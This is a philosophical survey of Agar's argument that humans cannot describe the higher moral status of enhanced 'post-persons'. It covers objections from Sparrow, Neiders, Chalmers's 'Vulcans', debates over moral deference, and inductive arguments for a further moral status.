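Reasoning differs from echolocation in a way that helps Agar's argument. A complete description of a method of reasoning also serves as instructions for using it, which is roughly what step 3 requires. For example, a psychologist who explains exactly how a calculating prodigy multiplies two eight-digit numbers has to list the steps, and anyone who can list the steps can work through them slowly on paper.

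But this causes trouble for step 4. Suppose a post-person could write down how it decides what to do as a very long list of instructions, each simple enough for a person to follow. A patient person might work through them for ten years and reach the post-person's decision. If this gives her the capacity, most literate adults are capable of being post-persons. If it doesn't, she has a full description of the reasoning without the capacity, and the thesis is false for reasoning of this kind. To avoid the problem, Agar would have to restrict the thesis to reasoning that includes steps people cannot follow even one at a time.

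### How well a being has to perform

According to step 4, even an "error-riddled, halting" performance would be enough. Agar says the other post-persons might find us particularly dull but should still accept us as their moral equals. This matches the threshold view of personhood among adults.

In *The perils of post-persons*, a commentary on Agar's paper, Sparrow (2012) remarks that we deny children personhood even though they may have some capacity for practical reason and for giving reasons. Many people would say that children are persons. He suggests that post-persons could likewise judge that we fall below the level they require. Sparrow doesn't direct this remark at step 4, but it counts against that step. If a child can reason a little and still fail the criterion, then a person could understand a little of a post-person's reasoning and still be a mere person.

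Agar's own comparison with a language school creates the same difficulty. A student in the intermediate Spanish class can struggle through an advanced text with a dictionary and many mistakes, but the school will not move her to the advanced class for that. If a higher status lies further along the same scale as personhood, as that comparison suggests, a halting grasp of the higher level doesn't give anyone that status.

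Step 4 is more plausible if the higher capacity is new in kind, so that a being either has it or lacks it. Agar's reply to the puzzle about thresholds requires practical reason to come in degrees, whereas his account of the inexpressibility problem works best if the new capacity does not come in degrees. He could combine them by saying that a large enough increase in practical reason would produce something new in kind, as McMahan thought had happened with self-consciousness. But then he would have to explain why people could not understand the earlier part of the increase and use that to understand the rest.

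### Seeing the effects without the reason

Step 2 depends on what makes a description adequate. Agar imagines a being that only just fails the criterion for a higher status. It might notice that beings like itself often suffer at the hands of beings unlike it. Its lower status could explain this, because the higher beings might be correct to spare themselves suffering by redirecting it to the lower ones. The being would see all this without truly understanding why its status is lower. Similarly, we might observe how post-persons act but understand very little about how they justify it.

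The observer knows even less than this suggests, because it would see the same pattern if the others were simply oppressing it. An enslaved person also sees people like her suffer at the hands of people who differ from her, though her moral status is no lower than theirs. To tell the two situations apart, the observer would need to assess the justification, which it cannot understand.

Neiders objects that Agar's account leaves the higher status of post-persons "epistemically and ethically sealed from us". If we cannot grasp what sets post-persons apart morally, they look to us like any other persons. Neiders compares them to the gods of Epicurus, who live in perfect happiness and take no part in human affairs, and says they are "great, but hardly make any moral or any other difference for us".

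The objection goes too far if it means that people would notice nothing. Agar expects that post-persons might use people in medical experiments, and people would certainly notice that. They could record which people the post-persons chose, and perhaps predict the next choice. The objection is stronger if it is only about morality, because people would have no grounds of their own for treating post-persons as superiors rather than as powerful criminals.

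### Whether the fault lies with the audience

Agar uses the argument to explain why constructive accounts, which try to show why their subjects would have a higher status, always disappoint. In *Why we can't really say what post-persons are*, he writes that the fault "is not in the accounts themselves" but in their audiences. A lecture on Kant would fail to convince a flock of sheep however good it was, and DeGrazia's account of the beings of 2145 could fail to convince human readers for the same reason.

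However, mere persons also wrote these accounts. If DeGrazia's account is faultless, a mere person has correctly described a higher status. If mere persons cannot do this, both the account and its readers lack something. Agar can say that DeGrazia described the right capacities without understanding why they matter, as a student might correctly copy out a proof they don't understand. But then nobody could tell from DeGrazia's account whether he had described the right capacities or just some impressive ones.

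In the book, Agar examines three attempts to describe a higher moral status: DeGrazia's post-persons with better moral dispositions, McMahan's freer and more conscious ones, and Douglas's enhanced cooperators. According to Neiders, he criticises all three for relying too much on a link between a being's moral dispositions and its status. Readers can recognise this mistake without being post-persons. If these accounts fail because they confuse being good with having a higher moral status, their failure is not evidence that better accounts would fail too, which weakens the case for blaming the limits of the audience.

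Sparrow argues that post-persons are "more easily conceived of than Agar suggests", and his examples avoid this mistake. He begins with theories that base moral status on interests. Philosophers in the utilitarian tradition have distinguished persons from many animals on the grounds that persons can want to go on living. A new capacity might similarly give post-persons interests that we don't have. Sparrow suggests telepathy, lives lasting hundreds of centuries, and pleasures we cannot imagine.

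The long lives are the clearest of these, because anyone who understands why it is bad to lose forty years of life can understand why it might be worse to lose thirty thousand. People would have no first-hand grasp of the unimaginable pleasures, but they know that pleasure is worth having, so they can partly explain why a being capable of much greater pleasures would have more at stake.

*Why we can't really say what post-persons are* extends Agar's criticisms to enhanced interests, but his argument doesn't seem to support the extension. A being doesn't need a special kind of reasoning to live for thirty thousand years or to enjoy itself, so step 3 doesn't apply. He could better reply that these examples describe beings with more to lose, not beings whose interests count for more. DeGrazia would make the same distinction, but Agar would then be conceding that people can describe one kind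 of stronger moral claim.

Sparrow also gives a Kantian example. He argues that what we accept as practical reasoning, or as a justification, depends on our way of life and on assumptions about basic human needs. Post-persons might develop their own practices of holding one another accountable and treat participation in those practices as the test for practical reason. Creatures that live for 100,000 years might regard us as "gadflies who cannot sustain a thought long enough to reason effectively".

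In this case people can say what the higher beings do and why they exclude us, since we give the same reason for excluding some other creatures. It is less clear that the post-persons would be right to exclude us. Humans could still reason about what to do and answer one another's complaints. If that was enough for personhood before the post-persons arrived, someone has to explain why their arrival raises the standard.

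### Sheep cannot describe anything

The thesis gets much of its appeal from a comparison with animals. Neiders takes Agar to assume that a dog is as clueless about persons as we are about post-persons. Persons exist even though the dog is clueless about them, so post-persons might exist too.

But dogs and sheep lack both practical reason and language. A sheep cannot describe even grass, which it knows well, so we would expect it to be unable to describe personhood whether or not a being needs practical reason to describe practical reason. The comparison therefore does not support steps 2 and 3.

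To find out which deficit matters, we would have to vary them separately, as with the modified sheep that can talk but has no practical reason. If the sheep gave a good account of personhood, the thesis would be false. If it spoke well about grass, weather and other sheep but not about personhood, that would be good evidence for the thesis.

Such a creature may be impossible. On some theories of language, someone who asserts that it is raining takes responsibility for the claim, and others may ask for her reasons and blame her if she lied. A sheep that learned to make assertions in this full sense would already be taking part in a practice of accountability, so giving it language would also make it at least partly a person. This would explain why practical reason and the ability to describe it go together, without showing that describing a form of reasoning requires performing it.

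People can already use language to describe experiments, invent technical terms and discuss things they have never encountered. If they cannot describe a higher moral status, the reason has to be more specific than the one that applies to sheep.

### Reasoners who feel no pleasure or pain

Sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is a different test. On many theories it gives sheep their moral standing, and Agar counts sentient beings that aren't persons as a moral category we already know. But Mihailov and Dragomir call sentience a "non-cognitive capacity". Feeling pain isn't a task that someone can perform haltingly or with errors, so steps 3 and 4 don't apply to sentience. The thesis therefore doesn't cover the difference between rocks and sheep, only that between sheep and persons.

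To learn what sentience looks like to a being without it, we need a being that reasons and talks but feels neither pleasure nor pain. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers calls such beings "philosophical Vulcans", after the outwardly unemotional Vulcans of *Star Trek*, who do have emotions but have learned to control them. Philosophical Vulcans consciously see, think and act, but they never experience happiness, suffering or any other good or bad feeling.

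Chalmers knows of no human being like this. The closest cases include Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of positive experiences.

Chalmers introduced philosophical Vulcans to argue against "affective sentientism", the view that only beings capable of good or bad feelings have moral standing in Buchanan's sense, which Chalmers calls "moral status". He thinks killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and that killing one is about as serious as killing a human being. He also considers people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they count as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why losing those feelings entirely should make an enormous moral difference.

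If Chalmers is right, a Vulcan may lack feelings without failing any criterion for moral standing. So to test what a being can say about a criterion it fails, we have to assume for the moment that affective sentientism is true. We can then imagine a Vulcan doctor who treats human patients and has studied pain for years. The four senses of describing a status give different results for this doctor.

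She can easily name the status, for example as "the standing of beings that feel". She can also describe feeling very well in functional terms, because she knows what injures people, which nerves carry the signals, how patients in pain behave, and which drugs help. She may well know more about this than any of her patients, but she has no first-hand grasp of pain.

The Vulcan doctor's explanation of why feelings matter is harder to assess. Chalmers says that Vulcans can have goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them. So the doctor knows what it is to be kept from a goal, and she can explain that pain prevents people from working, sleeping and thinking. But suppose a patient feels a sharp pain for one minute, which interrupts nothing and has no later effects. The doctor knows that the patient wants it to stop. If pain is bad because the person who has it wants it to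 stop, her explanation is complete. But if people want pain to stop because of how bad it feels, her explanation leaves out the reason they want it to stop. She could correctly add that pain feels bad, but she would have to take that on trust.

Chalmers quotes Kant's suggestion that rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure would recognise every object without being moved by any of them, so that everything would be the same to them. If Kant is right, the Vulcan doctor would have no goals, and her trouble with pain would be part of a much larger inability to understand why anything matters. Some philosophers also hold that having a desire involves feeling pleasure or satisfaction when it is fulfilled, or at the prospect of its fulfilment.

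Chalmers replies that we do many ordinary things that give us no pleasure. He adds that neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and argue that separate brain systems produce them, so either can occur without the other. A Vulcan could judge that a project was important and be motivated by that judgment. Chalmers's evidence comes from creatures that can both want and like things, so although it makes motivation without any capacity for pleasure more plausible, it doesn't show that such a mind is possible.

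Sheep have the capacity that constitutes moral standing on this theory but can't describe it, so having the capacity isn't enough for describing it. If Vulcans are possible, beings without the capacity can still describe almost everything about it, provided they have language and can reason well. The thesis still has some force when applied to one part of the description, the explanation of why the capacity matters.

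People who try to describe post-persons have language and general intelligence, as the doctor does, but they lack a way of reasoning. The doctor can study pain using abilities that don't depend on feeling it, whereas people might need the missing form of reasoning to understand why that reasoning matters.

### What remains of the thesis

The objections leave a narrower claim. Suppose a higher moral status rests on a form of practical reasoning whose steps people cannot follow, even one at a time. Suppose also that nobody can see why this reasoning raises a being's status unless they can follow its steps. Then people cannot explain, from their own understanding, why beings with this capacity count for more than people do.

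This is still enough to answer Buchanan if the higher status is of this kind, because he demanded an explanation. But people could still name the status and describe how post-persons behave. The argument also doesn't cover longer lives, greater pleasures, or more of the practical reason that people already have. And it doesn't rule out people believing a correct explanation because someone who understood it told them.

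The second supposition is more doubtful, and Agar doesn't defend it separately. The case of personhood gives it some support. Buchanan thought that others must reason with a person and not manipulate her like an object. The talking sheep, which sees an apology only as a way to end a fight, could not see what this rule requires. If the rule is central to the status of persons, the sheep needs practical reason to understand why that status is higher than its own.

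Someone who has never held anyone to account could still understand some other explanations of why persons rank above sheep. If the reason is that a person loses more by dying, for example, a sheep that could think about its own future might understand it.

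## Since 2013: whether deference overcomes the limit

A person who cannot work out why some beings rank above people might still accept that they do on the word of somebody who can. Agar himself proposed this response to the inexpressibility problem. He argued that in disputes about moral status, mere persons should treat the assessments of sincere, cognitively superior beings as in principle better than their own.

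Agar's model for deference is a moderately talented student of mathematics who trusts a better mathematician. If the student believes she is sincere and skilled, he should sometimes believe her even when her conclusion looks unlikely. Agar gives the example of the recurring decimal 0.999..., which mathematicians say equals 1. He writes that this still seems absurd to him, but he believes it because he defers to people with better mathematical judgement.

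There are no post-persons to ask, so people would have to estimate what they would say. Agar rests his case for a higher moral status on such an estimate. But the estimate is worth making only if the post-persons' verdict would deserve belief.

### Ideal judges

Agar appeals to the philosopher Michael Smith to explain why better thinkers should be better judges of morality. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that moral truths depend on what ideally rational and informed people would agree on. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he explains that he meant we have a reason to do something if it would bring about a desirable state of the world, and that a state is desirable if everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism would want it. The theory requires everyone's agreement to kemorality objective. Two people can have coherent desires and still want different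 things, so if each person's desires settled the matter for that person, there would be no single moral truth.

In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) sets out what full rationality requires on this theory. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has every relevant true belief, and deliberates correctly, which includes using her imagination when she considers her options. She isn't depressed or apathetic, and she wants her desires to fit together. None of these conditions specifies what she must want.

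Agar accepts that enhanced beings would never reach this ideal, since they could not know every morally relevant fact and could make mistakes. But he argues that they would come closer to it than people do, because they should know all the morally relevant facts that people know, and more.

However, coming closer to full information can lead a judge further from the truth. Suppose one juror has heard that the defendant's fingerprints were on the window, but not that he cleaned the windows for a living. She knows more than a juror who has heard neither fact, and she is more likely to convict an innocent man. Post-persons might also lack some of what people know. If Nagel was right that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat, a being with a very different mind might not know what it is like to be a frightened human patient. That knowledge seems relevant to whether the being may use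 the patient in an experiment.

It is also unclear whether the ideal judges would agree with one another. Smith argued that if they didn't, a person's reasons would depend on whatever desires she happened to have, and that this would be too arbitrary to justify anything. Sobel replied that his preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this way but still gives him a reason to choose chocolate.

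Sobel also points out that two people's desires can converge in Smith's sense even when they want different states of the world. If each wants the larger slice of cake for themselves, their desires converge because each wants "the larger slice for me". In the same way, ideally rational post-persons and human beings might converge on wanting priority for their own kind. This wouldn't show that post-persons count for more, since it would give both sides the same reason to put themselves first.

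Smith has since given up his original route to the theory, which he now says "leads to a dead end", though he still thinks morality is rational and objective. He now starts from what it is to be an agent that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it, and argues that all reflective agents of this kind are subject to moral requirements. On his current view, moral concepts are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world.

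If he is right, people already have the moral concepts they need, and post-persons would be better judges only because they knew more or reasoned better with the same concepts. Their verdicts would then be easier to trust, and it would be harder to see why people could never follow the explanation.

### Elms, arthritis and red

People can defer to others about what a word means as well as about whether a claim is true. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two trees were the same. But his word "elm" still applied to elms, not beeches, because other people in his community could tell them apart and he meant by the word what they meant. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

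Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He described a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. The man tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong.

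Burge thought that, before the doctor corrected him, the man had a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about some other ailment. He then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that uses the word "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including some in the thigh. There the man's sentence would express a different thought. So what someone thinks about can depend on how other people use a word that he only partly understands.

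Derek Ball applied this to Jackson's Mary in "There Are No Phenomenal Concepts" (2009). Loar had held that Mary gains a new concept when she first sees red. Ball argued that she could have had it all along by borrowing it from people who see colours, just as Burge's patient borrowed his concept of arthritis from doctors. This would explain how Mary can spend years wondering what it is like to see red and then find out after leaving the room.

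Torin Alter replied in 2013 that this doesn't remove the puzzle. Even if Mary has the concept in her room, she hasn't mastered it, and she depends on others for it. A defender of Jackson's argument can then ask why complete physical knowledge wasn't enough for her to master it.

If Ball is right, people could also borrow a concept from post-persons. Suppose post-persons lived among us and told us that they could "vell" and that velling gave them their higher status. Humans could then ask whether a particular child could vell, write laws about velling, and argue about whether it was dangerous. Their word would refer to a definite capacity even though none of them had it.

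Borrowing a word requires some understanding of it. Putnam remarked that there is little point in discussing tigers with someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is one. Burge's patient knew that arthritis was a painful condition, and he knew what it felt like and where he had it. To borrow the word "velling", people would need to know at least what sort of thing it was, perhaps from watching what post-persons did when they velled.

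Deference clearly supplies a name, which is one of the four things that "describing a status" can mean. "Velling beings" would be a better name than "post-persons" because it identifies the capacity that matters. Deference could also supply a functional description, if post-persons told people what velling does. It could even give people a true sentence to memorise and believe about why velling raises a being's status. But this would not improve their understanding of the sentence or give them a first-hand grasp of velling.

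Agar holds that an adequate description requires proper understanding, so by his standard the borrowed description would still be inadequate. Deference would give people a reason to believe in a status they still couldn't describe. It doesn't yet give them even a name for that status, because nobody uses a word like "vell" with understanding.

### Why 0.999... equals 1

Agar accepts the equation on trust, but there is a short argument for it that he could check:

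1. Let x = 0.999...
2. Then 10x = 9.999...
3. Subtracting x from 10x gives 9x = 9, because the endless nines after the decimal point cancel.
4. So x = 1.

The argument assumes that an endless decimal can be multiplied and subtracted like any other number. That assumption isn't safe for every endless expression. Let y = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + ..., where each number is double the last. Then 2y = 2 + 4 + 8 + ..., which is y without its first term, so 2y = y − 1 and y = −1, which would make a sum of positive numbers negative.

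The decimal 0.999... stands for the limit of the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, which is the number the sequence approaches. After n nines, the distance from 1 is 1/10ⁿ. This distance eventually becomes smaller than any given positive number, so the limit is 1. If 0.999... fell short of 1 by some tiny amount, a long enough finite string of nines would exceed it.

The subtraction in step 3 is also valid because the sequence has a limit. Nine times a decimal with n nines is 9 − 9/10ⁿ, which approaches 9. The sums 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on don't approach any number, so there is no number y to multiply.

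Neiders objects to Agar's analogy because an instructor could explain the material to the student, who would then no longer need to take it on trust. A student can in principle grasp what the instructor says, or at least it is clear how the student could come to share the instructor's world. Neiders sees nothing similar in the relation between people and post-persons.

Mathematics has cases that are closer to what Agar needs. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that no one can colour every whole number red or blue without giving the same colour to three numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. It is possible to avoid this for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Their computer-generated proof took up about 200 terabytes. Someone reading 1,500 characters a minute without stopping would need roughly 250,000 years to finish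 it.

Nobody will ever read this proof, but there are good reasons to believe the result. A separate program checked each line of it against fixed rules. People can understand the question, the rules, and why following the rules never leads from a possible colouring to an impossible one. They don't have to trust the program that found the proof, because the much simpler checking program would have rejected a mistake.

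A post-person's moral argument might be just as long. If it were written in a formal language, a machine could check whether the conclusion followed from the premises, but not whether the premises were true. Everyone in the colouring case agreed on the starting point, which was ordinary arithmetic. But an argument that velling beings count for more than persons would need a premise about what makes any being count for more, and people disagree about that or cannot understand it.

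Another reason Agar compares practical reasoning to mathematics is that neither seems to have an upper limit. He contrasts them with knowledge of English. Someone could in principle know every word and grammatical rule, and nobody could then know English better, because the language is fixed by what a finite community of speakers knows. But there are probably mathematical truths that no human will ever know. Agar thinks practical reasoning resembles mathematics because it makes no essential reference to what a community knows.

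Sparrow holds instead that what we accept as practical reasoning depends on our way of life. If so, practical reasoning is more like English than Agar allows. Post-persons might then be experts in their own practices without being authorities on ours, just as fluency in Latvian doesn't make someone a better judge of English.

Neiders doubts the comparison for a different reason. If practical reasoning means making the best decisions in some area by a given set of values, a physician who has to give a particular drug to a patient with a well-studied condition may have no room for improvement. Deciding which of two cities to move to is harder, because more values are involved and fewer of the relevant facts are known. More facts and clearer values would lead to a better decision, but Neiders thinks it is far from clear that they would make someone a better reasoner.

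### Recognising a moral expert

David Wasserman, who commented on Agar's paper in the same journal, objected to the idea that experts eventually work out moral truths by reasoning, as they do mathematical truths. He considered this extreme even for a moral realist, someone who thinks moral claims can be objectively true. He noted that Smith had pointed only to the gradual agreement people have reached about slavery, democracy, and the rights of women and workers.

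Those examples may even count against deference. Abolitionists persuaded people with arguments and evidence that anyone could assess, including the testimony of formerly enslaved people. They didn't rely on superior beings to certify that slavery was wrong. Defenders of slavery, by contrast, often claimed that the enslaved lacked the intelligence to judge what was good for them.

Even if there were moral experts, people would have to recognise them, and Neiders finds it unclear how they could. Writing about experts in general, Alvin Goldman suggested in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) that a novice choosing between two competing experts could look at five kinds of evidence: how well each argues, whether other experts agree, what credentials each has, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

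Goldman thought an expert's past success could be particularly useful, because a novice can often confirm a result without understanding how the expert reached it. Most people cannot calculate when the next solar eclipse will occur, but they can check whether the sky goes dark at the predicted time.

Ethics has no obvious counterpart to the eclipse. Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that people have no independent and uncontroversial way to check whether a supposed moral expert is usually right. Someone checking an adviser's reliability has to compare the adviser's moral judgments with her own, and where they differ, she has to decide who is mistaken.

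People could still partly test post-persons' moral judgment. If post-persons often made moral judgments that seemed wrong at first but that people came to accept after thinking them through, this would be evidence of good judgment on questions that people can eventually understand. But the claim that post-persons have a higher status is supposed to be beyond human understanding, so people would have to assume that the skill extended to questions where they could never test it. We make a similar assumption when we trust a mathematician on a hard problem because she solved easier ones, but other mathematicians can check her work.

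A post-person who had once been a mere person might be easier to trust, because they would have known both conditions. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who know both. If a fool or a pig disagrees with Socrates, he said, it is because the fool and the pig know only their own side of the question.

A woman's oldest friend might undergo the enhancement and report afterwards that post-persons do have a higher status. She knows that he was honest and fair before, and he remembers being a mere person, so his report would be better evidence than a stranger's. It would also show that the limit was removable for him, and perhaps for her, which would make Neiders's contrast with the student less sharp. But the enhancement might have changed his values as well as his understanding, and she couldn't tell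 from the outside which had changed. He would also belong to the group that his report favours.

### Believing a moral claim because someone said so

Some philosophers think something is wrong with moral deference even when the expert is reliable. McGrath described the problem in "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009). It seems odd for someone to say that eating meat is wrong, that he has no idea why, and that he believes it only because a friend told him. It wouldn't seem odd if he said the same about the boiling point of a metal. If there are objective moral facts and some people know them better than others, we need to explain why we should treat the two cases differently.

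This concerns "pure" deference, where the person already knows the ordinary facts and relies on someone else only for the moral conclusion. Someone who stops eating an animal because a biologist tells her it feels pain isn't deferring in this sense. Agar's proposal seems to require pure deference, or something stronger, since people wouldn't fully understand the facts that led to the moral conclusion.

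Alison Hills explained what such deference leaves out in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). She imagined Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and then realises that it raises a moral question. Instead of thinking about it, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes him. Hills allowed that Eleanor might now know that eating meat is wrong, but denied that she understood why.

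For Hills, someone who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation, put it in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself. She can also do this in similar cases where the details differ. Hills thought these abilities matter because acting well involves acting for the right reasons as well as doing the right thing.

A mere person who believed that velling raises a being's status would fail this test. She could repeat the explanation, but if she met a being that velled only in its sleep, or that had once velled but lost the ability, she couldn't work out whether it also had the higher status and would have to ask again. The test makes the gap between a borrowed description and understanding easier to see than Agar's talk of "properly" understanding a criterion does.

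Hills's objection may apply less to mere persons than to Eleanor, though. Eleanor could work out the answer about animals herself, and part of what seems wrong is that she doesn't try. If mere persons cannot understand why velling matters, they aren't avoiding thinking they could have done, and believing the truth on good authority might be the best they could do.

Paulina Sliwa defended moral testimony more generally in 2012. She pointed out that people often ask friends for moral advice, and that this can be responsible when they suspect their own judgment is clouded. In "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014), David Enoch argued that we should sometimes defer because it reduces the risk of wronging others. If someone knows that a friend is more reliable about a moral question but insists on following his own judgment, other people suffer from his mistakes.

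Enoch's argument doesn't clearly favour deferring to post-persons. If their claim to a higher status is true, people who reject it may wrong them, for example by refusing them the larger share of a scarce medicine. But if the claim is false, people who accept it may wrong the patients who go without the medicine. Deference reduces the overall risk only if there is enough reason to think post-persons are reliable on this question, so the problem of recognising an expert remains.

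### Experts who judge their own case

Agar asks people to defer only to sincere beings, but sincere beings can still be biased. Many aristocrats have sincerely believed that they were born superior. Post-persons would be deciding whether they deserve better treatment than the beings who must take their word for it.

Some simple numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose someone thinks it is as likely as not that post-persons rank above people. If they do, they will say so 95 per cent of the time. If they were unbiased and didn't rank higher, they would claim to only 5 per cent of the time, and hearing the claim should raise her confidence from 50 to 95 per cent. But if bias would lead them to make a false claim 60 per cent of the time, the same statement should raise her confidence to only about 61 per cent. (The calculation is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60).)

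On the same biased assumptions, she would learn much more from a denial. If post-persons said that they had no higher status than people, her confidence in their higher status should fall from 50 to about 11 per cent. People could therefore reasonably give more weight to post-persons who argued against their own interests, as some do in DeGrazia's story of 2145. But his post-persons disagree about their status, so someone who simply deferred to cognitively superior beings wouldn't know which of them to believe.

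People also judge in their own favour when they rank themselves above sheep. If bias were enough to discredit the post-persons' verdict, it would seem to discredit the human ranking too. People can answer that they have reasons for their ranking and can check those reasons for bias. They couldn't check the post-persons' reasons in the same way, so they would have more need to worry about who was giving them.

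In *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, Rakić (2015) offers a way to make post-persons more trustworthy. He thinks Agar is wrong to assume that the criterion for a higher status must be purely cognitive. People often know what they ought to do but fail to do it. Rakić's example is a man who has a sense of right and wrong but still grabs the last seat on a bus ahead of a heavily pregnant woman. Rakić's post-persons always act on their moral beliefs, and he thinks this difference is great enough to give them a higher status.

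Rakić then argues that post-persons make better moral judgments than mere persons, because morally enhanced persons do and post-persons are by definition morally enhanced. He concludes that anyone who cares about morality should accept what post-persons judge to be morally preferable, even if they decide to annihilate the human species. He finds it understandable that people would want to survive, but he thinks the post-persons' decision would necessarily be morally superior to that wish.

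The syllogism is valid, but acting consistently on one's moral beliefs doesn't make them true. An inquisitor who never hesitates to burn heretics has fully closed the gap between belief and action. Rakić also includes a better understanding of morality in moral enhancement, which does support his premise about judgment. But this again raises the question of how people could tell that someone understood morality better than they did. Even a better judge is sometimes wrong, just as a doctor who makes better diagnoses than her patients can still be wrong when they disagree with her.

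Rakić's proposal helps meet Agar's requirement that the beings be sincere. Beings who always did what they thought right would be less likely to lie about their status, at least if they thought lying was wrong. But the proposal wouldn't prevent bias in what they believed.

Deference is also hard to reconcile with Buchanan's view that others must reason with persons. Suppose a post-person tells a human patient that it may use her in a fatal experiment, and adds that she cannot understand why this is justified. It has given her no reason she can examine or answer. It might say that its higher status overrides her claim to such a reason, but she would have to take that on trust as well.

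## 2013 to 2018: inferring a status nobody can describe

Agar used an inductive argument to estimate what post-persons would say about their own status. His argument doesn't require anyone to know what the higher status is based on. In a passage from his book that Neiders quotes, he compares higher statuses to singularities in space-time, which physicists infer without observing them.

### From three statuses to a fourth

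Agar considers two hypotheses. On the first, some degree of improvement in the capacities behind moral status would lead cognitively superior beings to recognise a status above personhood. On the second, no degree of improvement would. His case for the first has three steps:

1. The abilities that make up practical reason, such as logical reasoning, abstraction and memory, have no upper limit.
2. The range of mental powers that people know directly already contains three moral statuses: the zero status of rocks, the status of sentient non-persons such as sheep and toads, and the status of persons.
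3. The range above people is limitless, so it is unlikely to contain no further status.

Agar calls this argument "moderately strong" and compares it with the reasoning behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Scientists know of intelligent life on only one planet, but there are billions of others, and since intelligence evolved on Earth, probably no law of nature prevents it from evolving elsewhere. Agar thinks his own argument is stronger because it starts from three observed statuses instead of one observed planet.

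If the argument works, people can have good reason to believe in a higher status without giving the description Buchanan demands. Sparrow, who disagreed with Agar about how hard post-persons are to imagine, still counted the argument among the "significant advances" in the debate. Mihailov and Dragomir, who wrote the most detailed criticism of it, concluded that induction cannot make up for the missing description and that Buchanan's doubts therefore stand.

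### Endless scales with few categories

The first step relies on Agar's contrast between English, which someone could in principle know perfectly, and mathematics, which nobody could. Mihailov and Dragomir think English is a bad example of a capacity with a limit. Many native speakers know its grammar and vocabulary as well as Shakespeare did, but he could do far more with the language. They suggest draughts instead, and say that software has worked out every combination of moves. In fact, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 only that neither player can force a win in the 64-square version, and they did so without examining every position. Even so, a player who always made the best move would have reached the limit of the game.

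Even if practical reason has no such limit, that only leaves open the possibility of a higher status. Agar accepts that both of his hypotheses are compatible with endless improvement. Ice changes state twice as it is heated, into water and then steam, and at many thousands of degrees it changes again, into a gas of charged particles called a plasma. A number rising steadily from minus ten also changes category twice, from negative to zero and from zero to positive, but it can then rise forever without entering a fourth category. We therefore cannot tell whether to expect a third change just from knowing that two have occurred and that the increase can continue.

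### What counts as an observed status

Agar counted rocks, but not the concept of roundness, among the things that have a moral status, because a choice between a rock and a person has a clear answer. Mihailov and Dragomir reply that knowing which of two objects to pick up doesn't show that both have a moral status, and that a status of zero is the lack of a status. They argue that people who talk about saving a rock from a fire are speaking as if it were a person, and that people who save jewellery are protecting something that matters to its owner.

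Agar could count changes instead of levels. There is one change between rocks and sheep and another between sheep and persons, whatever we call the position of rocks. In Buchanan's terms, however, the first is a change from having no moral standing to having some. Among beings that have moral standing, Agar has observed two levels and one change between them. One change is no more evidence than the astronomers' one planet, so he could no longer claim that his argument is stronger than theirs.

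In *The moral status of post-persons*, Hauskeller (2013) denies that we have sufficient grounds to expect radically enhanced people to have a higher status. He says talk of moral status is mostly a convenient shorthand for differences in capacities that strike us as morally relevant. Rocks have zero status because they cannot feel or think, so nothing we do to them affects them. If he is right, counting statuses gives us no evidence beyond what we know about the capacities. We rank a sheep above a rock because we already know that the sheep can suffer. To predict another level, we would need a reason to expect another capacity that mattered in a comparable way.

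Agar could answer that we can use a shorthand to make predictions. A botanist may use "poisonous" as shorthand for many chemical effects and still reasonably expect to find poisonous plants in an unexplored forest. But the botanist's expectation comes from experience with thousands of plants and some knowledge of why plants produce poisons. Agar could also ask whom Hauskeller means by "us", since a capacity that people cannot understand might strike better-informed beings as morally relevant.

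It is also unclear whether people observe moral statuses at all, since they observe what beings can do and how others treat them, and then judge how much each being counts. Sparrow suggests that mistreating beings of lower status may be part of how a society distinguishes those of higher status. He points out that people put human infants ahead of some animals that have a better claim to be persons. If he is right, some of the levels on Agar's list may reflect who has power. Agar says only that "many philosophers" acknowledge the three statuses, and philosophers who accept DeGrazia's Interests Model do not. For them, sheep and persons have the same status, so there is no series to continue.

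### More of the same capacity or a new one

A sheep ranks above a rock because it can feel. Neiders points out that persons are supposed to rank above sheep because of a completely different kind of capacity, such as mutual accountability, rather than because they feel more. If the pattern continued, post-persons would rank above persons because they had yet another kind of capacity, not because they had more practical reason.

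Mihailov and Dragomir make a similar objection. The two known moral statuses don't lie along a single scale, because one rests on sentience and the other on practical reason. If we knew instead that the cognitive abilities of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, gave its members one moral status, and that the greater abilities of *Homo sapiens* gave us a higher one, we could infer with more confidence that a further large improvement in the same abilities would raise status again.

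Agar has at least three replies. First, he could say that a large enough increase in a capacity amounts to a new kind of capacity, as McMahan thought had happened when self-consciousness emerged from abilities that animals have. Schwitzgebel also mentions that a superhuman being might have so much more of a relevant capacity that it differed from us in kind. This is coherent, but the change from rocks to sheep is no evidence for it, because rocks have no sentience to increase.

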